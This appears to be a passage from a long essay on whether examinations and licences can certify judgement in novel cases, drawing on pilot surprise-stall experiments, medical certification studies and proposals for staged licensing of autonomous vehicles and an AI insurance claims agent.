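The usual reply to these results is that real agents are more regular than the ones in the proofs. Driving examiners don't test whether a candidate would accelerate at pedestrians in green hats, and they don't fail anyone over the possibility. Training doesn't pick an agent at random from all those consistent with its test record. It tends to produce some kinds of behaviour and not others, and an auditor who knew which could draw a conclusion about many untested cases from a modest number of tests. This reply seems right but incomplete, and both Srivastava and Santos-Grueiro allow for it.

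But the auditor has to know what the regularity is. The video-game agent that ran past the relocated coin was regular, since it kept running to the end of the level. Engineers who test a bridge with twice its expected load rely on a regularity they understand, which is that a structure that survives the heavier load will also survive the lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software normally lacks any such scale of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under too great a load. A learned agent may lack one too. Unfamiliarity might not be such a scale, since an agent could handle a flooded data centre well and a switched-off door lock badly. To find out whether agents of a given kind extend their training sensibly, auditors have to put them in situations the agents did not expect. Examiners have been doing that with people for much longer than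 with machines.

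## How trained people perform when the situation is unfamiliar

Few workers are examined as often as airline pilots, who return to a simulator throughout their careers to show an examiner that they can handle an engine failure, a stall or a violent change of wind. The rules standardise these checks, so pilots usually know which emergency is coming and roughly when. An auditor could infer a lot from a standard test if pilots who pass it would also handle the same emergency in an unfamiliar form. Researchers have tested whether they would by changing what pilots expect, and sometimes by changing the emergency too.

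### The same emergency, announced and unannounced

In 2013, the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published an experiment on how pilots respond to emergencies. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, they gave eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in the form used in training, and all eighteen responded correctly to each one. When the same emergencies arose in circumstances the pilots had not practised, they often struggled or made critical errors. Geven argues that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, which drills don't teach. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is a stall can carry out the response without having to recognise the stall first.

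The new circumstances may also have made the emergencies harder to fly, regardless of what the pilots expected. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) separated the two explanations by giving twenty airline pilots the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot has to push the nose down to recover, even if the ground is close.

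The pilots first heard a briefing on the official recovery procedure and practised on eight stalls and other upsets, which are unintended attitudes or speeds that threaten loss of control. Each pilot then faced one announced and one unannounced stall, in an order that varied between pilots. The researchers told each pilot that the announced stall would happen over a landmark. For the unannounced one, they pretended that a different part of the session, about illusions of orientation, had begun. They asked the pilot to rate any sickness on a scale beside the throttle, and the stall started while the pilot was looking away.

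| Step in the recovery | Pilots who met it, stall announced | Pilots who met it, stall unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 (55%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Push the nose down before any strong roll or rudder input | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| React promptly to stall warnings and avoid setting off more | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Use the trim, which helps to hold the nose down | 9 of 20 (45%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

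No pilot met more of the criteria without a warning than with one, and five pilots met three fewer. The average response time rose from 2.0 seconds with a warning to 4.1 seconds without one, though some of that delay probably came from pilots looking away. The practice was short, and many pilots missed steps even when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues accept that fully proficient pilots might have been less affected by the surprise.

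These pilots had practised several stalls only minutes earlier, so a surprise test can expose a weakness even in situations the agent knows well. If a claims handler does badly on a surprise case involving the bankrupt lock maker, the auditor should also test the handler on an unannounced burst pipe before blaming the novelty.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had earlier surprised a larger group of pilots with a simulated stall. For *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (2014) briefed 45 airline pilots on the recovery procedure and told them that their first simulator flight was only for familiarisation. As they approached a Washington airport, a 74-knot tailwind built up within five seconds and the aircraft stalled. Ten of the 45 followed the whole procedure, and 19 kept the nose down until the stall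 warning stopped. The pilots then trained with an instructor, and the average pilot recovered well in the announced check that followed. An examiner who saw only that check would have thought much better of the group than one who saw only the surprise stall.

That comparison is harder to interpret than the Dutch one, because the pilots faced the surprise before their simulator training and the check after it. The procedure was also fairly new. Under the old one, pilots added thrust and tried to lose as little height as possible, so some of the mistakes were probably old habits. But ignorance doesn't explain all of them. One pilot knew the correct response well enough to say "get the nose down, get the nose down" aloud while failing to do it, and he said afterwards that he didn't know why he couldn't make himself act.

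He recovered, as did all the other pilots in both experiments. An auditor who marks by outcome would therefore record no failures, while one who marks by procedure would fail most of the pilots. I would not treat either mark as the true one, because the procedure exists to preserve a safety margin, and a pilot who doesn't follow it can still recover by luck.

 The pilot who talked himself through the recovery lost about 1,700 feet, having started roughly 1,950 feet above the ground.

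Full stalls happen about once in ten million flying hours in US airline service, according to a presentation published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. For unrecovered stalls to happen no more than once in a billion hours, pilots can fail to recover from at most one stall in a hundred. To support that figure with 95% confidence, an auditor would need to see 299 surprised pilots all recover. In the two experiments, 65 surprised pilots all recovered, which supports a failure rate below about 4.5%. The presentation also lists eight full stalls in US airline service over seven years, all of which ended in recovery. Adding them lowers the limit only to about 4%.

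This pooling treats the experiments as more alike than they were, since they used different aircraft and different tricks. It also yields a figure for pilots in general, from which we can infer little about any one pilot. An examiner can't surprise the same pilot with a trick 299 times, because the pilot will remember it.

### Emergencies outside the training

The pilots in the stall experiments at least knew the right response. *Airplane Upset Training Evaluation Report* (Gawron and Jones, 2002) describes a NASA study of 40 pilots in their first year with an airline, some of whom faced upsets for which they had no ready response. The pilots were in five groups of eight, with different amounts of upset training and aerobatic experience. All 40 recovered from windshear, a sudden change of wind that airline pilots routinely practise handling. But few knew that they could bank the aircraft to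 bring down a nose that was pointing too high. Very few thought of using more power on one side than the other to stop a roll caused by the rudder or the ailerons (the wing surfaces that control roll). The pilots' recoveries from stalls caused by ice were inadequate.

The study found no significant difference between the five groups of pilots, according to *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training* (Rogers, Boquet and colleagues, 2009). This counts against the obvious reading that the pilots did well where training had prepared them and badly elsewhere, because the groups with more upset training should then have done better overall. But with only eight pilots in each group, the study could have missed any difference that was not large.

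Rogers and colleagues also describe an experiment by Janeen Kochan, who tried to separate judgement from knowledge of upset procedures. By judgement she meant the ability to analyse an upset and learn from it, which is narrower than choosing well where no rule applies. Four groups of participants each faced three upsets in flight, and Kochan found that judgement contributed significantly to recovery, especially among those who knew little about the procedures. An auditor could adapt her design by presenting several unfamiliar insurance claims in sequence. Handling the third better than the first would suggest an ability to learn, which a single claim could not show.

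Rogers and colleagues tested whether skills learned partly on a desktop simulator transfer to a real aircraft. They gave student pilots ten hours of classroom teaching and ten hours on Microsoft Flight Simulator, then subjected them to upsets in an aerobatic aircraft alongside students without the training. In the first phase, the 28 trained pilots did better than the 30 untrained ones on six of nine measures, such as how quickly they adjusted the throttle. But they lost just as much height, which Rogers and colleagues considered the most important measure. The trained pilots failed to recover in six of 112 upsets and the untrained ones in eight of 120. Some skill had transferred to the aircraft, but an auditor who relied on the six favourable measures would have overestimated its value.

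Mike Gillen, a Boeing 737 captain, compared the performance of surprised crews with the standard for their licence. *Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) reports that 40 two-pilot crews from a major US airline flew one of two scenarios. In one, they were short of time and fuel when a landing-gear warning forced them to abandon the approach. In the other, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, as it did on the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. On a five-point scale, a score of 3 met the FAA standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Crews without special preparation fell below that standard on average, scoring 2.60 in the first scenario and 2.67 in the second.

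Other crews, who had a briefing and one hour of practice beforehand, averaged 3.70 and 3.72. Gillen had taught them to bring the nose to the horizon, set the power to 80%, level the wings, and only then work out what was wrong. Because the routine doesn't depend on recognising the emergency, it could help in two different scenarios. It is a fallback that gives the crew time to use their judgement. We don't know whether the routine would still help a year later, and Gillen called for research over longer intervals.

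### Practice that varies

Landman and colleagues suggested that less predictable training might protect pilots against surprise. Dutch researchers tested this idea with two groups of airline pilots, twenty in total, in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, a type that most of them had flown little. All of them practised controlling the aircraft when one side produced more thrust than the other or when the rudder failed. Both groups flew fourteen practice runs, and total flying time averaged about 30 minutes, with no significant difference between the groups.

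Ten pilots had predictable practice. Before each new exercise, the instructor told them what would fail and how to respond, and they practised each type of failure repeatedly before moving to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and learned what it was after their first attempt at each exercise. For this group, the researchers also mixed the types of failure and varied the timing, the wind and the side affected.

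The main test took place at a different airport, where the pilots had to clear a line of trees after take-off. During take-off the right engine gradually lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both problems separately, but never together and never through to a landing. Below about 80 knots, the remaining controls could not counteract strong uneven thrust, so if a pilot slowed down normally and then added power, the aircraft would start to roll. The pilots had to work out in advance that the landing needed more speed, or a steeper descent with very little power.

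Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four came down elsewhere and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group reacted to the roll by adding power, which made it worse. As they slowed through 80 knots, pilots with varied practice averaged 19% of full throttle on the good engine, and those with predictable practice averaged 56%. Because more power worsens the roll, this difference offers a physical explanation for the varied group's better results and makes luck a less likely explanation.

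An auditor who had watched only the practice sessions might have judged the wrong group better prepared. Pilots with varied practice generally took longer to identify the failures, because nobody had told them what to look for. The other pilots were faster and smoother in training because their exercise was easier, but they were much less ready for the test. An insurer could make the same mistake by ranking trainee claims handlers on how fast they clear routine files.

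The researchers also gave both groups an unexpected fault unrelated to uneven thrust. After take-off, the airspeed indicator began to read too low, and the error grew by one knot every second. To notice, pilots had to check the reading against other evidence, such as the aircraft's pitch and its response to the controls. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to name the fault and the predictable group took 136, a difference that was not statistically significant. Varied practice had apparently taught the pilots a principle about thrust and speed rather than a general skill at handling surprises, but the test doesn't rule out a useful general benefit. With nine usable results in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a 15-second disadvantage for the varied group to a 50-second advantage.

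The main result has limits too. Each group had ten pilots, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to nearly 100% after varied practice, and from 3% to 56% after predictable practice. The training was brief and the test followed almost at once, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last until a real emergency years later. Three pilots in the varied group happened to lose roll control during practice and may have learned from the fright, though the difference in landings remained significant without them. Not every change in training has such an effect. *Negative transfer of training*, a later FAA report, compared two ways of practising stall recovery and found few significant differences between them.

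The experiment gives auditors a reason to count an agent's training history as evidence. If two pilots got the same marks in a standard check, the one whose practice was more varied would probably handle an emergency that combines familiar problems better. Developers vary the training of learned agents for similar reasons, but the experiment doesn't establish whether this works as well for them as it does for people.

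### What a licence certifies

*Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) describes the purpose of licensing examinations as ensuring that a practitioner has reached at least a minimum level of competence to protect the public. Licensing bodies don't usually claim that the examinations measure judgement in unforeseen cases. A licence is usually required to enter an occupation, while certification is usually voluntary and shows a more advanced level, for example in a medical specialty. Besides examinations, a licence typically requires formal education and a period of supervised work, so a new doctor has already met many cases that no examiner chose, with a senior colleague nearby.

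The examination's designers study current practice in the occupation, write questions that cover it, and ask a panel of experts to set the pass mark. In the most common method, each panel member estimates what proportion of barely qualified candidates would answer each question correctly. If the estimates average 0.65 over 200 questions, the pass mark is 130. Each question also needs an answer that experts can agree on. The lock claim would be hard to include because handlers rarely meet such claims and experienced handlers might disagree about how to settle it.

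Margolis and colleagues use a framework by the measurement specialist Michael Kane, which breaks the argument from a score to a licence into four steps:

1. The score correctly records what the candidate did in the examination.
2. The candidate would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
3. Performance in the examination predicts performance at work.
4. The prediction is good enough to justify granting the licence.

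Professional testing bodies know how to show that a test is scored soundly and that its results generalise to other questions. Showing that the results predict performance at work is much harder. A doctor who picks the right treatment on a multiple-choice test may do something else on a busy ward, and patients' health also depends on the doctor's colleagues, the equipment and whether patients take their medicine. Ideally, researchers would compare people who passed with people who failed, but they can't do this for a compulsory licence because those who fail can't practise, so they have mostly studied voluntary certification.

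Margolis and colleagues cite many such studies. Among heart attack patients, treatment by a certified internist or cardiologist was associated with 19% lower mortality than treatment by an uncertified one. If 10% of the uncertified doctors' patients died, about 8% of the certified doctors' patients would. Certified internists were also five times less likely to face disciplinary action. Doctors in the top quarter of examination scores had 17% higher odds of following diabetes care guidelines than those in the bottom quarter, which would raise a 50% rate of compliant care to only about 54%.

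Certified doctors may also be more diligent than uncertified ones, work in better hospitals or treat patients who are less ill. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Two studies came closer to an experiment by comparing doctors of similar age before and after a change in the rules on maintaining certification. In one, women who had not previously had breast screening were 8.5% more likely to get it if their doctor had to maintain certification. In the other, the requirement saved $167 per patient a year without any loss of quality. These results make it more plausible that certification programmes themselves improve care. They don't show that an examination detects who has good judgement, since the requirement may improve care by making doctors study.

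However, Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, reviewed the literature and found no strong support for the assumption that certified internists have better patient outcomes. Margolis and colleagues cite several more recent studies, so this conclusion may be out of date. But Margolis and Lipner work for organisations that run medical examinations, so readers should allow for possible bias.

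Even a perfect examination of doctors could predict only part of what happens to patients. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (2025), which studies the three-step US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), attributes 5% of the variability in patients' likelihood of dying in hospital to differences between doctors and 12% to differences between hospitals. Most of the rest presumably depends on the patients. Differences between doctors still matter when the number of deaths is large, but their effect is small enough to be hard for researchers to detect.

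Examination scores predict other examination scores more easily than they predict ratings of performance at work. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* (2023), a review of studies of doctors in specialist training, found that licensing scores in family medicine predicted later test results but were not associated with ratings of the doctors' progress in core competencies. The ratings may themselves be poor measures. Kane objects to studies of this sort because the validity of the second measure also has to be established.

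The outcomes in these studies also come mostly from common conditions with established treatments, such as heart attacks and diabetes. They are good evidence that certified doctors do better in cases like those the examination covers. Patients whose symptoms match no textbook description are so rare that they would barely affect the averages, just as one lock claim in 50,000 would barely affect an insurer's error rate.

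### When experience can be trusted

People often trust an experienced professional in an unfamiliar case for their experience rather than their certificate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied firefighters and other experts whose quick decisions were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether their intuition is right.

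Poor feedback can make an expert worse. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease.

Flying meets the regularity condition very well, since the aerodynamics are the same on every flight, but feedback on rare events is hard to get. A full stall happens once in ten million flying hours, so almost no airline pilot learns about stalls from daily work. Nearly all the feedback comes from simulator scenarios that someone else has chosen. If those scenarios are always announced, pilots get excellent feedback on how they respond to a stall but none on whether they can recognise one. A claims handler soon hears about a mistake in a burst-pipe payment, but may wait a year for a court's view of an unusual refusal,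 and never hears from the customers who gave up.

Examiners need feedback as well. They never see how a candidate they failed for a compulsory licence would have practised, and they may not learn how a candidate they passed handled the first unfamiliar case. An experienced examiner's feeling that a candidate "has good judgement" may therefore rest on little more than how convincingly the candidate talks about it.

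Kahneman and Klein's conditions describe the environment in which the expert learned, so an auditor still has to ask whether the new situation obeys the same regularities. It did for the Dutch pilots who faced two failures at once, because the combination was new but thrust and speed affected the aircraft just as they had during practice. The faulty airspeed indicator broke a regularity that pilots rely on throughout their careers, and both groups took about two minutes to identify the fault. Long experience may make such a case harder, because it gives the expert good reason to trust the misleading cue.

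### The claims that accreditation supports

Of the four claims an auditor might make, human accreditation gives good support to the claim that the agent will do well on cases like those in the examination. The outcome studies in medicine support this claim, though the effects they found are moderate and the causes uncertain. Airlines' safety record is also consistent with it. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* (2025) reports 40 fatal accidents per million flights in 1959 and 0.14 in recent years, and attributes a significant part of the improvement to pilot training. Better aircraft, air traffic control and a second pilot in the cockpit must have contributed as well, so an auditor can't infer from the record how good any individual pilot's judgement is.

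A standard check is weak evidence that the agent will notice an unfamiliar case, because the examiner announces the case. An unannounced case is more informative, provided the auditor is clear about what the agent has to notice. In the Dutch test with two failures, twelve of the twenty pilots named the rudder failure, although all twenty said afterwards that they had noticed the aircraft becoming harder to control. Of the ten pilots with varied practice, five named the failure but nine landed safely. Those who landed safely without naming it had sensed enough to fly cautiously. A claims handler who refers the lock claim upwards with the note "something odd here" may likewise have noticed enough.

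The evidence suggests that people who have learned a principle through varied practice can apply it to a new combination of problems that obeys the same principle, at least soon afterwards. None of these experiments shows that such people would do better when the principle itself no longer applies, and neither a licence nor a clean series of announced checks shows that a person has learned a principle this way. Employers rely instead on supervision, colleagues to consult, and a belief that a competent adult will show common sense outside the syllabus. That belief is usually reasonable about people, but anyone who proposes to license machines in the same way would need separate grounds for believing it of them.

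## Licensing machines as people are licensed

A licence lets its holder act within stated limits, and the authority that grants it can withdraw it. Engineers have argued for at least a decade that machines should earn permission in this way. Some would give the machine something like a driving test. Others want far more evidence than any human candidate has to produce, because an examiner can't assume a machine has the common sense that employers expect of a competent adult.

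### Permission that grows with the evidence

The most detailed proposal is *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US Department of Defense. It covers machines that may keep learning after they enter service, so that the same input can produce different behaviour a year later. Nobody can test such a machine exhaustively, and testing may never end. The paper therefore suggests that an authority license it for particular missions in particular conditions, much as a driver's licence covers cars but not motorcycles.

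Their example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. Strong wind pushes it off course and makes it misjudge its speed, which is dangerous near trees and power lines. The authority might first license it for light winds over flat terrain, then for strong winds or obstructed terrain but not both, and finally for general use. Flights under the narrower licences supply evidence for the wider ones. The general licence also needs its own evidence, because success in each condition separately doesn't guarantee success in both together. All ten Dutch pilots with predictable practice had rehearsed two faults separately, but eight missed the runway when the faults came together.

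Each licence would rest on a set of "dependability cases". Each case consists of a claim (for example, that the drone will not fly into obstacles), evidence for the claim, and an argument that connects the two. The evidence can include mathematical proofs about the design, test results, earlier certificates for related claims, the machine's record in similar conditions, and the developer's record.

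To mark the machine's behaviour, Tate and colleagues would use what they call a normative oracle, which combines an answer key, a grader and a score. The answer key needn't contain the ideal decision. It may be hard to choose a good path through rough terrain, but anyone can see afterwards that a vehicle got stuck. The oracle can therefore mark some decisions in situations for which nobody prepared a reference answer. It would help less with the bankrupt lock maker, because after a wrong refusal the file is closed and perhaps nobody complains.

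Tate and colleagues also borrow from the training of people the idea that a trainee who keeps responding sensibly to unforeseen situations has probably learned something real. They don't say how many such responses would be enough. In *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, Tate (2019) adds that testers should measure how the machine reaches its decisions. A vehicle that hits a tree may have failed to see it, failed to recognise it, failed to understand that trees are solid, or planned a bad path. It may also have hit the tree deliberately to avoid something worse. Tate argues that a certifying body could trust a machine in untested situations if the machine consistently acted for the right reasons.

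That is the proposal's main answer to novelty, and it depends on whether testers can find out what the reasons were. They are more likely to succeed if the vehicle has separate components for seeing and planning than if a single large network does both. The 2016 framework was also more a research programme than a working scheme. Tate and colleagues concluded that existing methods could not support putting machines that learn into service.

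### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, divide an autonomous system into three layers and ask how a regulator could certify each.

- **Reactions** are fast, low-level control, such as keeping a car in its lane. Engineers already have standards and test methods for much of this.
- **Rules** state what the system must do in situations that people understand well, such as stopping at a red light. Software can sometimes prove that a decision-making program always obeys a rule, but someone must first translate the written rule into a formal one. In 2020 nobody could automate that translation.
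- **Principles** are general priorities for situations in which no rule applies or a rule has to give way. A car might briefly drive on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash.

Judgement in a novel situation depends mostly on the principles, where a certificate is weakest. A proof might show that the car always ranks human life above traffic law, but not that it will recognise when the two conflict. Fisher and colleagues deliberately leave open what makes a decision good, but they insist that a regulator may need to know why a system acted, since a car that speeds because it has misread the limit differs from one that speeds to avoid an accident. Even the second car might be acting illegally, because German law at the time did not allow drivers to exceed the limit to save a life.

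The amount of autonomy also matters. Under what Fisher and colleagues call conditional autonomy, a person can look away but must take over when the system requests it, so human judgement remains available. Under high autonomy, the operator can leave the system alone, so the system's own judgement has to be good enough.

According to the University of Maryland thesis *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, US Navy engineers certify that an aircraft is safe when a qualified pilot flies it. The pilot's qualification depends largely on the commanding officer's trust in the pilot's decisions under abnormal conditions. The engineers' certification assumes a qualified pilot, and that assumption fails when there is no pilot. The thesis proposes specifying the limits within which the machine may act on its own, along with a procedure to help software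 developers keep it within them.

The thesis also analyses flight-test data from an autonomous system that performed a pilot's task. The system succeeded under controlled conditions but failed in conditions that nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement. This is a clear example of a successful controlled test that did not predict performance outside it, although one system can't show how machines in general behave.

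Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy pilot, has worked on adapting human licensing examinations to autonomous systems. The blog post *What a Navy Pilot Says About Driverless Cars* (2018) reports that she wants driverless cars to pass a vision test. California tests human drivers' eyesight, but at the time it had no such test for the combination of cameras, radar and other sensors that a driverless car uses to detect its surroundings. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, she argues that people should concentrate on certifying autonomous weapons properly instead of demanding that a human control each one. The quality of the certification would then matter more, because fewer people could correct a mistake.

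Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, wants a national driving test for self-driving cars. The car would have to turn left across traffic without a green arrow, stop at a stop sign, and give way to a small pedestrian (Krisher, 2024, *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*). Liu describes this as a minimum standard that would keep incompetent vehicles off the road, and accepts that no test could prevent every crash.

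### What a short driving test takes for granted

The main objection to a test like Liu's is that it is adequate for people only because the examiner already knows a lot about them. According to the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, most licensing tests examine eyesight, knowledge of the rules, and skill at the controls. AutoTrader.ca's *Licensed to Self-Drive* (2015) points out that they test little beyond competence in normal conditions. The examiner doesn't need to check whether a candidate who stops for a pedestrian would also stop for one in a carnival costume, knows that a power cable lying in the road is dangerous, or wants to avoid a crash.

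A machine could pass a driving test and still lack abilities that nearly all people have. Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, the Michigan researchers, give fallen power lines and flooded roads as examples of things that the sensing systems of their day might fail to recognise. A car with that weakness could still read every road sign correctly.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the examiner's conclusion depends on background knowledge. Suppose 95% of sound drivers pass the test and 20% of unsound ones do. If 90% of the people who take it are sound, about 98% of those who pass will be sound. If the examiner gives a new kind of machine only a 10% chance of being sound, the same pass raises that chance to about 35%. The test provides equally strong evidence in both cases, and the results differ because of what the examiner had reason to believe beforehand.

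The objection can be overstated. Human examiners' assumptions sometimes fail too, as the crashes of newly licensed drivers show, and AutoTrader.ca notes that a well-engineered car won't necessarily be less safe than an inexperienced driver. The dependability cases are meant to give a machine's examiner evidence in place of the missing assumptions. But the short test then becomes a small part of the licence instead of nearly all of it.

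### Longer tests, secret tests and many copies

A test for machines can be much longer than a test for people. A candidate who drives for 40 minutes makes a few dozen decisions, while a simulator could require a driving program to make millions. But the simulator won't test how the program responds to a fallen power line unless someone has programmed one.

Examiners can also repeat surprise tests on a machine, because it needn't remember the last one as a pilot would. An examiner who controls a driving program can restore it to its state before the test and present a different surprise, 299 times if necessary, or run 299 copies at once. The cases must differ, because if the program always responds to the same input in the same way, 299 identical runs amount to one trial.

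Secrecy needs more care with machines because the developer may learn from the test even if the machine doesn't. If the developer keeps the car's camera recordings of the examination, it can train the next version on them. Two German trials did not keep their routes secret. The Technical University of Munich's *Autonomous Driver Licence* (2025) offered entrants to a 2025 demonstration in Munich detailed sensor recordings and a lane-level map of the route. TÜV-Verband's *Simulationsprojekt Überprüfung einer Realfahrt im Rahmen der Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung* (2026) scheduled a week in April 2026 for mapping the route of a trial drive in Berlin that June. Many automated vehicles normally use advance maps, so this was a fair test of how the car would work in service, but a poor test of how it would cope somewhere unfamiliar.

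Identical copies have a drawback too, because they share their faults. Suppose 2% of the drivers an examiner passes are bad. Among 10,000 human drivers, that means about 200 bad ones. With 10,000 copies of one program, there is a 98% chance of no bad drivers and a 2% chance of 10,000. The average number of bad drivers is 200 in both cases, but the worst outcome with the program is fifty times that. I think this justifies a stricter examination for a program that will run in many vehicles than for a single driver.

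Revoking a licence after a failure works faster for machines that are copies of each other, since an authority that finds a fault in one can stop them all. But someone has to notice the failure and report it, and revoking the licence can't undo the harm that revealed the fault. The threat of losing a licence probably makes some people drive more carefully, but it can affect a machine's behaviour only through the company that built it.

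### A claims agent in four stages

Granting permission in stages limits the harm that a mistaken examiner can do. Sivak and Schoettle doubted that this could work for cars as it does for teenagers, who start with restrictions and improve with practice. They argued that a car either has the hardware and software for snow or does not, and that driving in sunshine will not supply them. That seems too strong for a system that learns general features of roads from its data, but it is sensible not to treat miles driven on dry roads as evidence of how a car will handle snow. They accepted restricted licences for vehicles whose makers exclude certain conditions. A car might have a provisional licence that rules out night and snow until an improved version passes an unrestricted test.

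An insurer could apply the same idea to its claims agent. As an illustration based on the rule of three, 59 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 5%, 299 a rate below 1%, and 2,995 a rate below 0.1%.

| Stage | What the auditor tests | What the agent may then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 past claims drawn at random, with every draft decision sound | Draft decisions, each of which a handler checks and signs |
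| 2 | 2,995 of those drafts on burst pipes and storm damage, with no serious error | Settle these two kinds of claim alone, up to £1,000 |
| 3 | 299 drafts under each remaining heading, plus 59 invented claims that fit no heading, hidden in the ordinary queue; the agent must refer all 59 | Settle any listed kind of claim up to £5,000, and refer everything else |
| 4 | 59 new invented claims, with a panel of senior handlers judging afterwards whether each decision was defensible | Also spend up to £500 on urgent needs in an unlisted claim before referring it |

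At stage 3, the agent should refer the claim about the bankrupt lock maker. At stage 4, it could also pay for part of the family's hotel stay that evening. The licence never lets the agent decide alone whether the policy covers the doors, because 59 invented claims are weak evidence about unlisted claims in general, and a mistake about coverage could affect many customers.

The agent would need a new examination after a serious error, a year without a full check, new policy wording, a relevant court ruling, or a change to the model, its instructions or the payment system. A sudden fall in the number of referrals would also require one, since the agent might have stopped detecting odd claims. After a serious error, the agent would go back to drafting until the auditor found the cause.

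The claims agent needs judgement to recognise when a claim falls outside its licence, a weakness that the drone's licence largely avoids. A drone can measure wind speed and turn back when the wind exceeds the limit, but the agent must decide whether a claim fits a listed heading. If it files the lock claim under theft, it will settle the claim and appear to have stayed within its licence. The money limits still apply, which is a good reason to include limits that the agent doesn't have to interpret.

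### What an update does to a licence

After its test, a machine can change overnight, much faster than a human driver does, and its developer may still call it by the same name. The 2,995 sound drafts in the example are evidence about the version that wrote them, and are evidence about its successor only if the auditor has grounds to think the two behave alike.

Tate and colleagues say that every design change requires work both to make the change and to license the changed machine, possibly with different limits. They recommend regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether anything has got worse. If a machine that learns in service has deteriorated, it may be possible to return it to its original state. A growing mismatch between its decisions and the standard could also trigger a "recall" of that unit.

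The insurer's auditor could rerun all the stored claims on an updated agent in a night, though people would still have to mark the answers that differed. If every answer matched, that would show only that the update had preserved the old answers. The new version might still handle the lock claim better or worse, even if its answers on burst pipes were unchanged. The auditor therefore also needs to repeat the tests with invented claims, and to write new ones if the developer has seen the old ones. With 118 invented claims per examination and an update every month, that would mean writing about 1,400 strange but believable claims a year.

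Engineers would like to avoid re-examining the whole machine after a small repair. Tate and colleagues hope for a theory of how licences for separate components combine, so that when one component changes, the evidence about the others would still hold. This could work for a car with a separate braking controller. It would help much less with a language model, because further training on one topic can alter its behaviour on others.

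A licence can also become outdated while the machine stays the same, as when a court strikes down an exclusion clause. An authority that re-examined agents only after updates would miss this.

### Public trust and reliability

*Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may trust an autonomous system more readily if it passes a familiar test, such as a driving examination, than if it satisfies a technical checklist. Liu similarly argues that cities would be less resistant to vehicles that had passed his test. Both may well be right about public opinion. A researcher could check that by asking people how much they trust the vehicles, but checking reliability would require comparing how vehicles that passed and vehicles that failed go on to perform.

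A familiar test can increase trust by more than the evidence justifies. People who hear that a car has passed its driving test may assume it has everything they would expect of a neighbour who had passed, including the common sense that the examiner never tested. Publishing what the test did and didn't cover would reduce this risk, though people would probably pay less attention to the exclusions than to the pass.

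Some of the examinations so far have been openly promotional. The Munich scheme awarded a "symbolic" licence at a press ceremony, and the Technical University of Munich's *The ultimate challenge for autonomous driving* told entrants that it would be "a strong message for your communication work". The scheme still provided some check on the demonstration rides, because the inspection company DEKRA tested the vehicles beforehand and each needed a safety driver. *Watch driverless Hyundai take American driving test* describes a video in which an accredited examiner assessed a driverless Hyundai by the criteria for human drivers. The car did well, but the test was unofficial and the car did not receive a licence.

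### What authorities had adopted by late 2026

By late 2026, several authorities had adopted staged permission for driverless vehicles, but the rules in California, Germany and Britain all required much more than a driving test. California's revised regulations date from 28 April 2026 (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The manufacturer must also submit a structured safety case, which resembles the dependability cases that Tate and colleagues had in mind.

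Even if a car drove 50,000 miles without a failure, the rule of three would support only the claim that it fails less than once every 16,700 miles or so, which is little more than an average American drives in a year. That much driving can reveal a poor vehicle but is too little to show that a vehicle is good, so the assessment depends mostly on the safety case.

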